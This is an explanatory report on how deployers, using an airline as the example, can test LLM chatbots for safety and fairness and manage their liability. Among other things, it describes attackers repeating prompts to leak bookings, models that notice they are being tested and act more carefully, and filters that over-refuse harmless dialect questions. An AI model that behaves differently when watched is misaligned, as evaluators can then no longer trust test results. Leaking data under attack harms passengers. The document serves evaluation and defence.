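In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic gate flagged nothing. The main reason was a design mistake. Nobody had connected the LLM judge's scores for each conversation to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot broke down, did not reply or violated a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 220.

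The judge's scoring form was also too narrow. It had categories for understanding the customer, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice, but none for mistakes in the shopping cart or in confirming an order. Of the 114 notes about such mistakes, 113 ended up under tone of voice. Many of these faults were visible only across several messages, such as when a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked the chatbot to confirm an order that might contain milk.

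No formula can correct the results of a gate like this one. It never flags any answer, bad or safe, so the correction's numerator and denominator are both zero. An airline can easily detect the problem by running a few conversations with known failures through the whole testing process. If the gate passes them, its other passes are no evidence that the model is safe.

Zhang and colleagues examined one company's product, and other gates may work much better. Their case still shows why an airline should ask what its tests can detect before treating a row of zeros as reassuring.

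### Test questions are not a random sample of real ones

The rule of three assumes that the airline draws its test questions at random from those that passengers will ask. In practice, staff write the questions they can think of and use software to generate variations, so the test will miss some of the things passengers ask about.

Reworded versions of a question also add less information than the same number of new questions. Suppose the airline writes 160 questions and has software reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of a question always succeed or fail together, the 1,600 tests are equivalent to only 160 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 1.9% instead of 0.19%. The real figure probably lies between the two.

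However, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test with only one wording of each question can therefore miss a serious weakness, so the airline needs varied wording as well as many separate subjects.

Test sets designed to provoke bad answers, such as Litmus, instead overstate how often a model will fail in use, because few real users try to do this. They are useful stress tests, but the airline cannot predict its yearly failures by multiplying their failure rate by a million.

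Once the chatbot has real users, the airline can measure its failure rate in actual use most directly by having people grade a random sample of conversations, within privacy law. Before release, the closest alternative is a small trial with real customers, provided staff check answers before they can do harm.

### The same question can get different answers

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so a chatbot that answers a question safely in a test can give a dangerous answer to the same question the next day. Testers in three of the Singapore pilot's 17 cases reported difficulty getting repeatable results.

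Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models. Each model answered each request once using its most likely wording, then 10,000 times with normal randomness. An automatic judge scored the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
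|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the last column, a request counts if the judge flagged even one of 10,000 answers as harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of answers. The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if every answer were safe. But the judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, so unless it was much more accurate with that model, false alarms cannot explain most of the 74%.

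One harmful answer in 10,000 may not matter to an airline if hardly any passengers make the request that triggers it, but it matters much more if thousands do. Asking each test question several times helps to find such failures, but a limited budget is usually better spent on more questions than on repetitions. For organisations that cannot repeat every question, IMDA suggests running the full test once and then repeating the questions that produced borderline answers.

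The airline can also reduce randomness by lowering the model's temperature setting, if the developer offers one. This makes answers more consistent, but it doesn't make the model safer if it consistently gives the wrong refund rule. Garcia-Lorite and Merino start a new session for each request to keep repeated tests independent, but they acknowledge that nobody outside the developer can verify this independence when the model is closed.

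### Attackers keep trying

Attackers choose their questions deliberately. Suppose a particular trick makes the chatbot reveal another passenger's booking once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 100 attempts would probably miss the problem, but an attacker using software to try the trick 3,000 times would have a 95% chance of success.

Attackers also learn from each reply, and a fixed set of known attacks doesn't test for that. Mohiuddin suggests measuring how long red-teamers take to get past the safeguards, which seems a better test if the red-teamers are skilled.

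Limiting the number of attempts can help. If the airline blocks an account after 20 suspicious messages, the attacker in this example has about a 2% chance of succeeding with each account. But an attacker may open many accounts, so the airline still needs strict permissions in the booking system.

### Some models notice that they are being tested

Testers of leading models have reported, including in 2026, that the models' outputs sometimes include comments that a scenario looks like a test. A model that detects a test might behave more carefully than it would with a real customer.

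Suppose the chatbot recognises half of the 1,600 test questions as tests and always answers those safely. Only the other 800 answers are evidence of how it would answer real passengers, so the upper limit after a clean result doubles to about 0.38%. If it recognised every test, a pass would give no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

The possibility that a model recognises a test is a greater concern with elaborate scenarios, such as one that tempts an agent to break into a computer system, than with a routine question about baggage. The airline can reduce the risk by basing its test messages on real ones, including typing errors and irrelevant details, and by avoiding obviously invented names. It can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a sample of live conversations. A large gap would show that the test is a poor guide to real use, but not necessarily that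 the model recognises tests, because the questions may differ too.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare failures without running tens of thousands of tests. The method uses near misses. For example, two questions may both get safe answers in a test, but the chance of a harmful answer may be one in a million for the first and one in a thousand for the second. The second is a near miss, and it is a warning even if no harmful answer has appeared.

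The researchers first estimate this probability for each test question. They then take the ten highest estimates, measure how quickly they rise towards the most dangerous questions, and extend that trend to a larger number of questions. When the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

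For example, suppose the worst question in a typical set of 100 has a 10^−4 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in a set of 1,000 has a 10^−3 chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be −2.25 for 10,000 questions and about −1.7 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 questions would then have about a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone asked it.

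Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of experiments, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they encourage organisations to release a model too early.

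If a forecast of 100 failures a year is off by a factor of ten, the real number could be ten or 1,000. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten most dangerous questions in the test, and they assume later questions will come from the same mix as the test questions. The researchers did not study a changing mix or attackers who adapt.

Cost is another obstacle for deployers. For most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model. Customers often cannot do this, so they would have to estimate the probability by asking each question many times. With 900 questions and 100 answers each, the airline would save on writing questions but would still have to collect and mark 90,000 answers.

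Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers from fewer test answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary repeated testing with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers. It could estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

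This requires access to the model's internals, so an airline with the expertise could use it on an open-weight model but not on a closed model it rents. For airlines that can't use it, the forecasting research is more useful as a reason to investigate near misses. If a chatbot almost recommends flying too soon after surgery, staff should try many more questions on that subject instead of recording another pass.

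### Why a pass expires

A test result applies only to the version the airline tested. A new model can make the result out of date, but so can other changes. A supplier can adjust the filters, and staff can upload a new refund policy that contradicts an old one. Passengers can change too, for example when the airline opens a route to a country whose language nobody tested.

Tessa, a chatbot from the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shows how badly this can go. Researchers designed it to help prevent eating disorders by giving replies that people had written in advance. A trial with 700 women found that the chatbot reduced their concerns about weight and body shape. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a generative AI feature.

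In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for the people Tessa was meant to help. The charity took Tessa offline. It said nobody had told it about the change, which it would not have approved. Cass said the upgrade was part of their contract.

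The trial provided much stronger evidence than most deployers collect, but it tested a chatbot that could only give prepared answers. Once the supplier added generated text, the results no longer covered everything Tessa could say. A short test with questions about dieting might have revealed the problem, if the charity had known about the change.

An airline can avoid some surprises by choosing a fixed version of a model, where the developer offers one, and testing the replacement before the old version is withdrawn. It should also decide in advance which events require new tests:

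| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer changes or retires the model | Everything, before switching if possible |
| A supplier changes a filter or adds a feature | Everything the change could affect; the full set if the supplier will not explain it |
| The airline changes the system prompt | The full set, since a small change in wording can affect unrelated answers |
| Staff replace a company document | Questions that depend on it, including some that the old version answered differently |
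| The chatbot gets a new tool or wider permissions | Unauthorised actions and prompt injection |
| The airline adds a language or a new group of customers | New questions from those customers, not just translations of old ones |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Prompt injection, even though the chatbot itself has not changed |
| A serious failure occurs in live use | Similar questions, after finding out why the original test missed it |

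Some changes are unannounced, so the airline also needs a regular check. Suppose the chatbot normally gets 1% of answers wrong, and each week staff mark its answers to 200 randomly chosen questions. If they investigate whenever they find six or more errors, they will have a false alarm slightly less than once a year. If an unannounced update raises the error rate to 5%, they have about a 94% chance of noticing in the first week. But if the rate of a dangerous kind of answer rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the weekly check will almost certainly miss it.

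## Why is safety assessed separately from fairness?

A system can pass every test for dangerous answers and still treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason, so fairness needs its own check. Daly and colleagues separate the two subjects in the opening lines of their paper. They link unfair AI systems to harm to society, and unsafe models to the lawsuits and bad publicity that worry deployers.

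The rest of the paper separates the two less firmly. Its prototype shows a model's scores for social bias next to its scores for safety, and its definition of safety covers whether the developer trained the model only on licensed data. An unlicensed book in the training data doesn't make a chatbot's advice dangerous. Deployers care about unlicensed data mainly because it could lead to legal trouble, as discrimination can. So a good reason for separating safety from fairness would have to be about something other than who bears the consequences of a failure.

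### Two systems that would pass the wrong test

Suppose the airline's program for screening job applicants sends 60% of one group and 45% of another on to an interview. Nothing it writes is rude, false or dangerous. Each rejection looks ordinary by itself, because the program rejects many people from the first group too. The problem appears only when someone compares the two rates. Dividing 45 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.75, and under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate.

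The comparison also needs enough applicants. With 20 in each group, those rates would mean 12 and 9 interviews, and a program with equal pass rates would produce a gap at least that large by chance about four times in ten. The airline would need roughly 170 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose a health chatbot tells every parent who asks, regardless of sex or language, to give a child ten times the safe dose of a painkiller. A comparison between groups would find no difference, but a pharmacist could tell from one reply that nobody should use the chatbot.

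A company could improve a fairness score by making its product more dangerous. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 1% of English speakers and 3% of Malay speakers, raising the English figure to 3% removes the gap. Identical answers can also carry different risks, since an adult dose of a medicine that is fine for most customers could injure a child or someone with kidney disease.

Each dangerous dose a chatbot recommends is a failure whatever the other customers receive, while a rejected applicant's treatment may be unfair only because similar people in another group did better. This contrast between one output and many is not perfect. Some unfairness is visible in a single sentence, such as a comment that a candidate suits a caring job because she is a woman. Measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice also takes many outputs, as the calculations about clean test results showed.

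### How parity testing works

IMDA describes two tests for bias in decisions. Both begin with a list of characteristics that should not affect the result, such as religion or race in hiring. Parity testing then compares how often and in what way the application is wrong about each group. Testers need realistic cases with verified right answers, and enough qualified and unqualified people in every group.

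Suppose the airline has such a set for its hiring program, with 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 540 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 60 (15%) | 90 (15%) |
| All applicants who pass | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 90% | 80% |

The pass rates are the same as before, with a ratio of 0.75. In both groups, a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of passing and an unqualified applicant has a 15% chance. Specialists call equal chances for qualified applicants true positive rate parity, and equal chances for unqualified applicants false positive rate parity. A program that satisfies both has equalised odds. This program is fair by that standard, although it fails the four-fifths rule.

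It also fails a third standard, positive predictive value parity, which concerns how far a manager can trust a pass. The share of passing applicants who are qualified is

t × q / (t × q + f × (1 − q))

where q is the share of the group that is qualified, t is the pass rate among qualified applicants, and f is the pass rate among unqualified ones. Here t and f are equal for both groups, so the difference in q alone produces the 90% and the 80%. Unless the program makes no mistakes of one kind or the other, it cannot have equalised odds and equal predictive value while the groups differ in q. IMDA cites this general difficulty as the impossibility theorem of machine fairness.

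Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to use. IMDA suggests that an employer who most wants to avoid missing good candidates should compare the pass rates of qualified people, especially if a manager will review the results and can catch weak candidates. Without a reviewer, the employer may care more about whether a pass is reliable. This advice is sensible for an employer, but a rejected applicant might choose differently, and testing cannot settle that disagreement.

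The answers marked correct in the test set may themselves be unfair. If the airline defines "qualified" by past promotions, and its managers used to overlook women, a program that copies their judgement will score well. Parity testing can show that the program agrees with the labels equally well for both groups, but someone still has to judge whether the labels are fair. IMDA distinguishes this ethical question from the statistical one.

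### Changing one detail at a time

Perturbation testing doesn't require testers to know the right decision for each case. Testers take a case, change a detail that should make no difference, and see whether the decision changes. The airline could run 500 CVs through its program twice, once with a typically male name and once with a typically female one. If the decision changes for 40 CVs, the flip rate is 8%.

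The 8% figure may partly reflect randomness, because a language model can change its decision even when the CV is identical. If 35 of the 40 changes favour the male name and five favour the female one, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the changes divide evenly, the model may simply be erratic, which is a different fault from bias. Running some unchanged CVs twice would show how much of the 8% is due to randomness.

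Removing names and gender from the CVs is not enough, because other details can reveal them. IMDA gives the example of military service in Singapore, which suggests that a candidate is male and Singaporean. Testers should change these indirect clues too, and test combinations of traits, since a program might treat women and carers fairly in general but mark down women who are carers. The program's explanation can also get worse while its decision stays the same, so people or an LLM judge should read its reasons as well as count its decisions.

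Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells a tool that scores applicants' interview answers. In Singapore's testing pilot, the firm Asenion invented candidates of different genders and races, gave them identical answers, and compared the groups' results using the four-fifths rule. The rule seems too lenient for this test. A fair tool should give every group almost the same result when the answers are the same, yet pass rates of 50% and 41% would satisfy the rule because their ratio, 0.82, is above 0.8. The rule makes more sense for real applicants, whose qualifications differ.

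IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias in decisions. Each use has its own definition of fairness, relevant characteristics and right answers, so a test for a hiring tool would be little use for assessing a loan system. The lack of a benchmark is only limited evidence for a separate fairness check, because IMDA recommends no general benchmark for data leakage either, and leakage is clearly a safety problem. IMDA also says testers can usually reuse their accuracy test questions for parity testing, as long as every group has enough cases.

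### Different claims in court

Discrimination law lets people sue over harms that other kinds of liability hardly cover. Under American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a claimant must show: a significant disparity, the specific practice or selection criterion at issue, and a causal link between the two. Employers can defend some practices, for example by showing that an age disparity came from a reasonable factor other than age.

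Moffatt's claim against Air Canada concerned one customer's loss from one wrong answer. The claim didn't depend on whether the chatbot misled other passengers equally often. A job applicant bringing a disparate-impact claim, however, needs evidence about other applicants. The EU's product liability rules would not help that applicant, because they don't cover the loss of a job opportunity.

Legislators and regulators have sometimes treated safety and fairness together. Colorado's abandoned law would have required reasonable care, the standard used in negligence, to protect people from discrimination. Rite Aid's settlement requires the company to measure a system's errors and compare them between demographic groups as part of the same testing.

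### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about AI in hiring shows how much legal risk unfairness can create. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

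Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software, as Mobley alleged. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She noted that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, so an airline that used such a tool could also face a claim.

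In May 2025, Lin allowed the plaintiffs to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She reasoned that whether the software had a disparate impact on older people had the same answer for all of them, even though their qualifications varied. At that stage, she only had to find the allegations plausible.

The case survived two more challenges in 2026. In March, Lin ruled that job applicants, not just employees, could bring this kind of age claim. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so an employer's exposure may depend on where it is. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June Lin let people across the country pursue claims under California law, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the misconduct from its California headquarters. Workday won on some points in that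 ruling but lost on most, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and block wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

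Workday points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is a good idea, but these statements are poor data for it because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejection, whatever software the employer used. A useful comparison would need the pass rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer, broken down by age.

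That breakdown by age may not exist. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Without applicants' ages or a reliable way to estimate them, nobody can run a parity test for age, however many applications there are. A perturbation test would not need applicants' ages, if the expert could run altered CVs through the software.

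Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use, "or even identify", characteristics such as race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools might respond to other information. Mobley's CV listed his graduation in 1995 from Morehouse College, an all-male, historically Black college, which gives a reader a good idea of his age, sex and race. Establishing whether the software gave any weight to such details would take more evidence than Workday's statement about training.

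For deployers, the case against Workday suggests that unfair models, like unsafe ones, are a problem for companies and not mainly for society. Workday has spent more than three years defending itself, and trade journals have followed the case closely, though no one has yet proved discrimination. Customers that switched on the same features have reason to worry too.

### Failures that belong to both checks

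Hateful content is the clearest overlap between safety and fairness, because it concerns social groups but can be identified from a single reply. IMDA puts insults and stereotypes under undesirable content, together with violence and self-harm, and keeps a separate category for biased decisions. This division works well for open insults, but less well for a hiring program that recommends a woman while praising her as naturally suited to looking after people. A count of decisions would miss the stereotype because the recommendation is favourable, and a filter built to catch slurs would probably miss it too.

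IMDA warns that harmful remarks can be sarcastic or coded and that cultures differ in what they find offensive. A joke about religious dietary rules may seem harmless in one country and blasphemous in another. A test set translated from English may therefore miss remarks that would offend the airline's passengers in a new market. The staff who know the local groups best may be working on fairness rather than safety.

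Unequal protection between languages is harder to assign to either team. Vulcan found that guardrails can fail in one language and not another, and a good overall score can hide the failure. A chatbot that passes its safety threshold could therefore still be several times more dangerous for Malay speakers than for English speakers. A fairness team that looked only for biased decisions might not test a chatbot that isn't used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

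Even a test without failures can leave this gap. If only 160 of the 1,600 questions are in Malay, the upper limit on the failure rate is about ten times as high for Malay as for the whole test. To support the overall limit in both languages, the airline would need about 1,600 questions in each. Airlines whose passengers speak 20 languages will rarely pay for that, but they could test the most dangerous topics in every language, or have staff answer questions on those topics in untested languages.

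Safeguards can also treat groups unequally by refusing too much. A filter might mistake ordinary words in a dialect for abuse and refuse harmless questions from the people who speak it. Tightening the filter could then make the chatbot safer on average but less useful to that group. The airline can check for this by comparing how often the filter wrongly refuses requests in each dialect, which is a parity test on a safety filter.

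### Why a separate check is easier to drop

When fairness has its own test, a company short of time can skip that test. A study of American hospitals led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota suggests how often this may happen. In the 2023 survey it used, 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals had AI or other predictive models, mostly to forecast how patients' health would develop. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

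More than a quarter of the hospitals that checked accuracy did not check for bias, even if every hospital that checked for bias also checked accuracy. They already had local data and people able to analyse it, but some may have lacked reliable records of patients' race or language, or had too few patients in some groups for a meaningful comparison. More hospitals have since checked most of their models for bias, though accuracy checks are still more common.

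Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to check their models, and those that relied on outside developers were less likely to. Yet a hospital that buys a model needs a local check more than one that built a model for its own patients, because the developer may have used data from a very different population. Nong worries that poorer hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit the people they treat.

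The study doesn't prove that separating the checks caused the gap, and accuracy is only one part of safety. Combining the checks could also hide the fact that one was skipped. Hong Kong's privacy regulator counted tests for reliability, robustness and fairness together, so readers can't tell from its figure how much attention fairness received. The organisers of Singapore's pilot recorded unfair bias separately, so readers could see that testers had skipped it for two applications whose deployers considered it a high priority.

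### Which differences would remain if one team did both?

Even if the airline gave one team enough time and money to test both safety and fairness, that team would still need two different methods. It would have to compare people or groups to find unfair decisions, and read replies to find dangerous advice. If it tested either system in the opening examples using only the method suited to the other, it could miss the problem. The difference is one of principle because the team would need both methods however the airline organised the work.

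Organisations would also still have to choose between definitions of fairness. Safety involves judgement too, for instance about how many harmless questions a chatbot may refuse to block one harmful reply. But hardly anyone objects to fewer dangerous doses, whereas the airline in the example above cannot equalise its pass rates without giving up something else that many people would call fair. Testers can calculate the consequences of each definition, but someone who is responsible for hiring and can defend the choice to applicants should make it.

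Safety and fairness also conflict over data. The safest way to prevent leaks is to keep details such as race, religion and disability away from the hiring program, and perhaps not to collect them at all, but parity testing requires them. The airline can reduce the conflict by storing these details separately, where testers can reach them but the program cannot. It would still hold sensitive information that it could otherwise have avoided collecting.

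Most of the other differences are organisational. The airline may send discrimination claims to its employment lawyers and injury claims to others, but it pays for both, and either can bring embarrassing press coverage. The safety and fairness test questions overlap, the same people can often mark the answers, and a new version of the model can invalidate both sets of results. Fairness testing does not inherently need a later date or a smaller budget.

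The best arrangement is probably a single assessment with separate pass conditions for safety and fairness. A weighted average like the one in Daly and colleagues' prototype would let strong resistance to prompt injection offset biased decisions, even though that resistance doesn't help a rejected applicant. The airline should decide before testing how large a gap between groups would stop a release, and a good safety score should not offset that gap. The amount of testing can still vary with the model's use. A chatbot that only explains baggage rules needs little testing for biased decisions, but it should work safely in every language it accepts. The hiring program needs thorough parity and perturbation tests before it ranks any applicants.

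## How far do testing, contracts and insurance reduce the deployer's exposure?

Even a well-tested chatbot will sometimes fail. If the failure leads to a claim, the airline that deployed the chatbot can point to its test records in court, try to recover money from the developer under their contract, or claim on its insurance. But standard contracts let it recover very little of a large loss, and since January 2026 American insurers have had ready-made wording they can use to exclude generative AI from their policies.

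### Test records as evidence

Test records are most useful in a negligence claim, which fails if the airline took reasonable care. A good record shows which risks the airline considered, what thresholds it chose, which version it tested, what failed and what staff did about it. It should date from before the release, because notes staff write after a complaint are weak evidence of earlier care.

A judge would compare the airline's testing with what a reasonable company would do, which is not always what most companies do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo, and the court found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, an airline could not excuse a lack of red teaming by pointing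 out that few other organisations do any.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI risk management framework, already carry some legal force because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. An airline that follows a published method such as IMDA's may therefore have a better argument than one that invents its own. However, the paper concerns developers of the most advanced models, and a judge may expect less of an airline whose chatbot answers baggage questions.

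None of the rulings described earlier gave a deployer credit for its tests. Air Canada offered no evidence of testing, and the judges in Hamm criticised Aesthetify because it could easily have made its fix before launch. These cases suggest that a lack of testing can count against a company, but they don't show how much testing would have satisfied the court.

Careful testing is not a defence under strict liability, but the test records can still help the airline. If a court presumes that the chatbot was defective, the airline can use them to argue that it wasn't, or that something else caused the injury. Records showing that the model was at fault may also help the airline recover money from the developer. They help less with the narrow defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, because the airline would have to prove that better testers would have missed the defect too.

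### When a test record helps the claimant

Suppose the airline asks its chatbot 200 questions about flying after surgery, and three of the answers wrongly approve the flight. The launch is a week away, so a manager notes the failures and releases the chatbot anyway. With 1,000 such conversations a year, the airline should expect about 15 dangerous answers. If one in 100 of those leads to a $500,000 injury, the expected loss is

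15 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $75,000 a year

Sending all such questions to staff might cost $5,000 a year. Under the Hand formula, the airline was negligent, and an injured passenger's lawyer can take the failure rate from the airline's own files. That record lets the lawyer prove that the airline knew about the danger, whereas otherwise the lawyer would have to prove that it should have known.

This gives companies a reason not to look for faults or record them, but a court can also hold a company responsible for dangers it should have found. Rite Aid's failure to ask its vendors about accuracy and its missing paperwork both became part of the case against it. It is safer to fix each serious failure before release. For lesser ones, the airline can record who accepted the remaining risk and why, though an imminent launch would not persuade a judge.

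### The defence in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, an AI act in force since January 2026, removes part of the disincentive to test. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation of the act through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The same protection applies if the defendant learns of the violation from feedback or by following state agency guidelines. It also applies if an internal review finds the violation and the defendant substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's profile for generative AI.

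The defence does not expressly require the company to fix what it found, or to find it before the attorney general does. Legislators can hardly have meant to protect a company that discovers a violation and ignores it, but a court would have to read that limit into the text. Other parts of the act encourage repairs. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing, and a continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. The attorney general also can't seek a penalty over a system that hasn't been deployed, so a company should face no penalty under the act for faults it finds and fixes before release.

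The defence is of limited use for an ordinary chatbot, because most of the act's bans on private companies require intent, such as an intent to discriminate or to encourage self-harm, and testing will seldom reveal a company's own intent. The defence is more useful under the act's rule that health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A clinic's tests might show, for example, that the notice never appears on mobile phones.

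An airline whose chatbot accidentally invents a refund rule does not break the act, so it would not need the act's defence. The act gives individuals no right to sue, and its defence applies only to actions brought by the attorney general, so it would not protect the airline from a passenger's negligence claim. When investigating a complaint, the attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics and known limitations, so the state may obtain a company's test results.

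### What the developer's contract covers

Under the standard terms, the developer mostly doesn't have to pay the airline, even if a fault in the model caused the harm. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, as supplemented by OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. A newer version of OpenAI's services agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the same 12-month limit on liability, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

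| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check the model's outputs | Customer, who must also warn users to check facts | Customer |
| Promises about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Claims against the customer that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims against the developer that the customer covers | Those over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks certain rules | Those over the customer's application or content, or over use that breaks the agreement |
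| Limit on most other liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Both developers give an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, but only for intellectual property claims, such as copyright. If a novelist sues the airline because its chatbot reproduced a chapter, the developer may have to pay for the defence and any damages, and the 12-month limit does not apply. The indemnity does not cover a passenger's lawsuit over dangerous medical advice. Covering copyright claims makes sense because the developers chose the training data and the airline cannot inspect it. The same reasoning would support covering dangerous behaviour that only further training can fix, but neither developer offers that.

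The copyright promise also has conditions. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's own data, from changes to the output, or from combining the service with other companies' technology or content. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply where the customer used the output "in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. A literal reading could exclude almost every application, because a deployer's chatbot always combines a model with other software. A customer would argue that the exclusion applies only if the combination caused the infringement, but OpenAI's wording is less clear on this than Anthropic's.

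OpenAI also withdraws the cover if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant safety features. An airline that switches off a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions could lose its copyright cover, so it should keep a record of its filter settings.

Google offers similar protection for both its training data and its models' outputs. Google Cloud's list of covered services includes Gemini, but only generally available versions used through the Vertex AI interface. OpenAI also excludes test versions. A copy of Google's terms in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* limits the protection to services the customer pays for, and excludes output the customer uses after receiving notice of a claim. An airline that tests a free or preview model may therefore have no indemnity, even if real passengers use it.

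Anthropic requires its customers to tell users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The airline could put this warning under the chat window, which might help a little in court, since the Munich judges stressed that Google's overview carried no warning. But the tribunal in Moffatt saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. A general warning is also a weak defence against a passenger who asked the chatbot because the airline offered it as a source of information.

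Customers also indemnify the developers. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to their applications. If an injured passenger sued OpenAI over the airline's chatbot, OpenAI could ask the airline to pay, even if the model was partly at fault. The 12-month limit would not protect the airline, because it does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering only claims over the customer's data or its use of the service in breach of certain rules.

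Large buyers can get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for American government buyers, approved in April 2026, does not require the customer to give an indemnity, and it removes the limit on liability for death or injury caused by the supplier's negligence. The indemnity is probably missing because federal law restricts agencies' open-ended promises to pay, so a private company may not get the same concessions.

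### How a liability cap divides a large loss

Suppose a travel agency pays a developer $50,000 a year for the model behind its chatbot. The chatbot tells a customer who has just had surgery that a long flight is safe, the customer suffers a serious blood clot, and a court orders the agency to pay $2 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months of fees, the agency can recover at most $50,000 and must cover the other $1.95 million itself. The cap rises with the agency's use of the model, even though a single wrong answer can cause serious harm at any level of use.

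The agency might not recover even the $50,000. It would have to show that the developer broke a legal duty to it, which is difficult when the terms contain no promise of accuracy. Both sets of terms also generally exclude indirect losses and lost profits, and the developer might argue that compensation owed to a customer is an indirect loss. The cap would hardly matter for a claim as small as Moffatt's 812 Canadian dollars, but the agency would still face the other obstacles.

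The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Kierans and colleagues describe it, limits liability for radiation damage from a nuclear accident to the most insurance the industry can obtain, and is meant to ensure that victims receive compensation quickly. By contrast, a liability cap in a developer's contract only settles how the developer and the deployer share a loss, with no such fund behind it. The injured customer can still claim the full $2 million from the agency, but bears part of the cost if the agency cannot pay.

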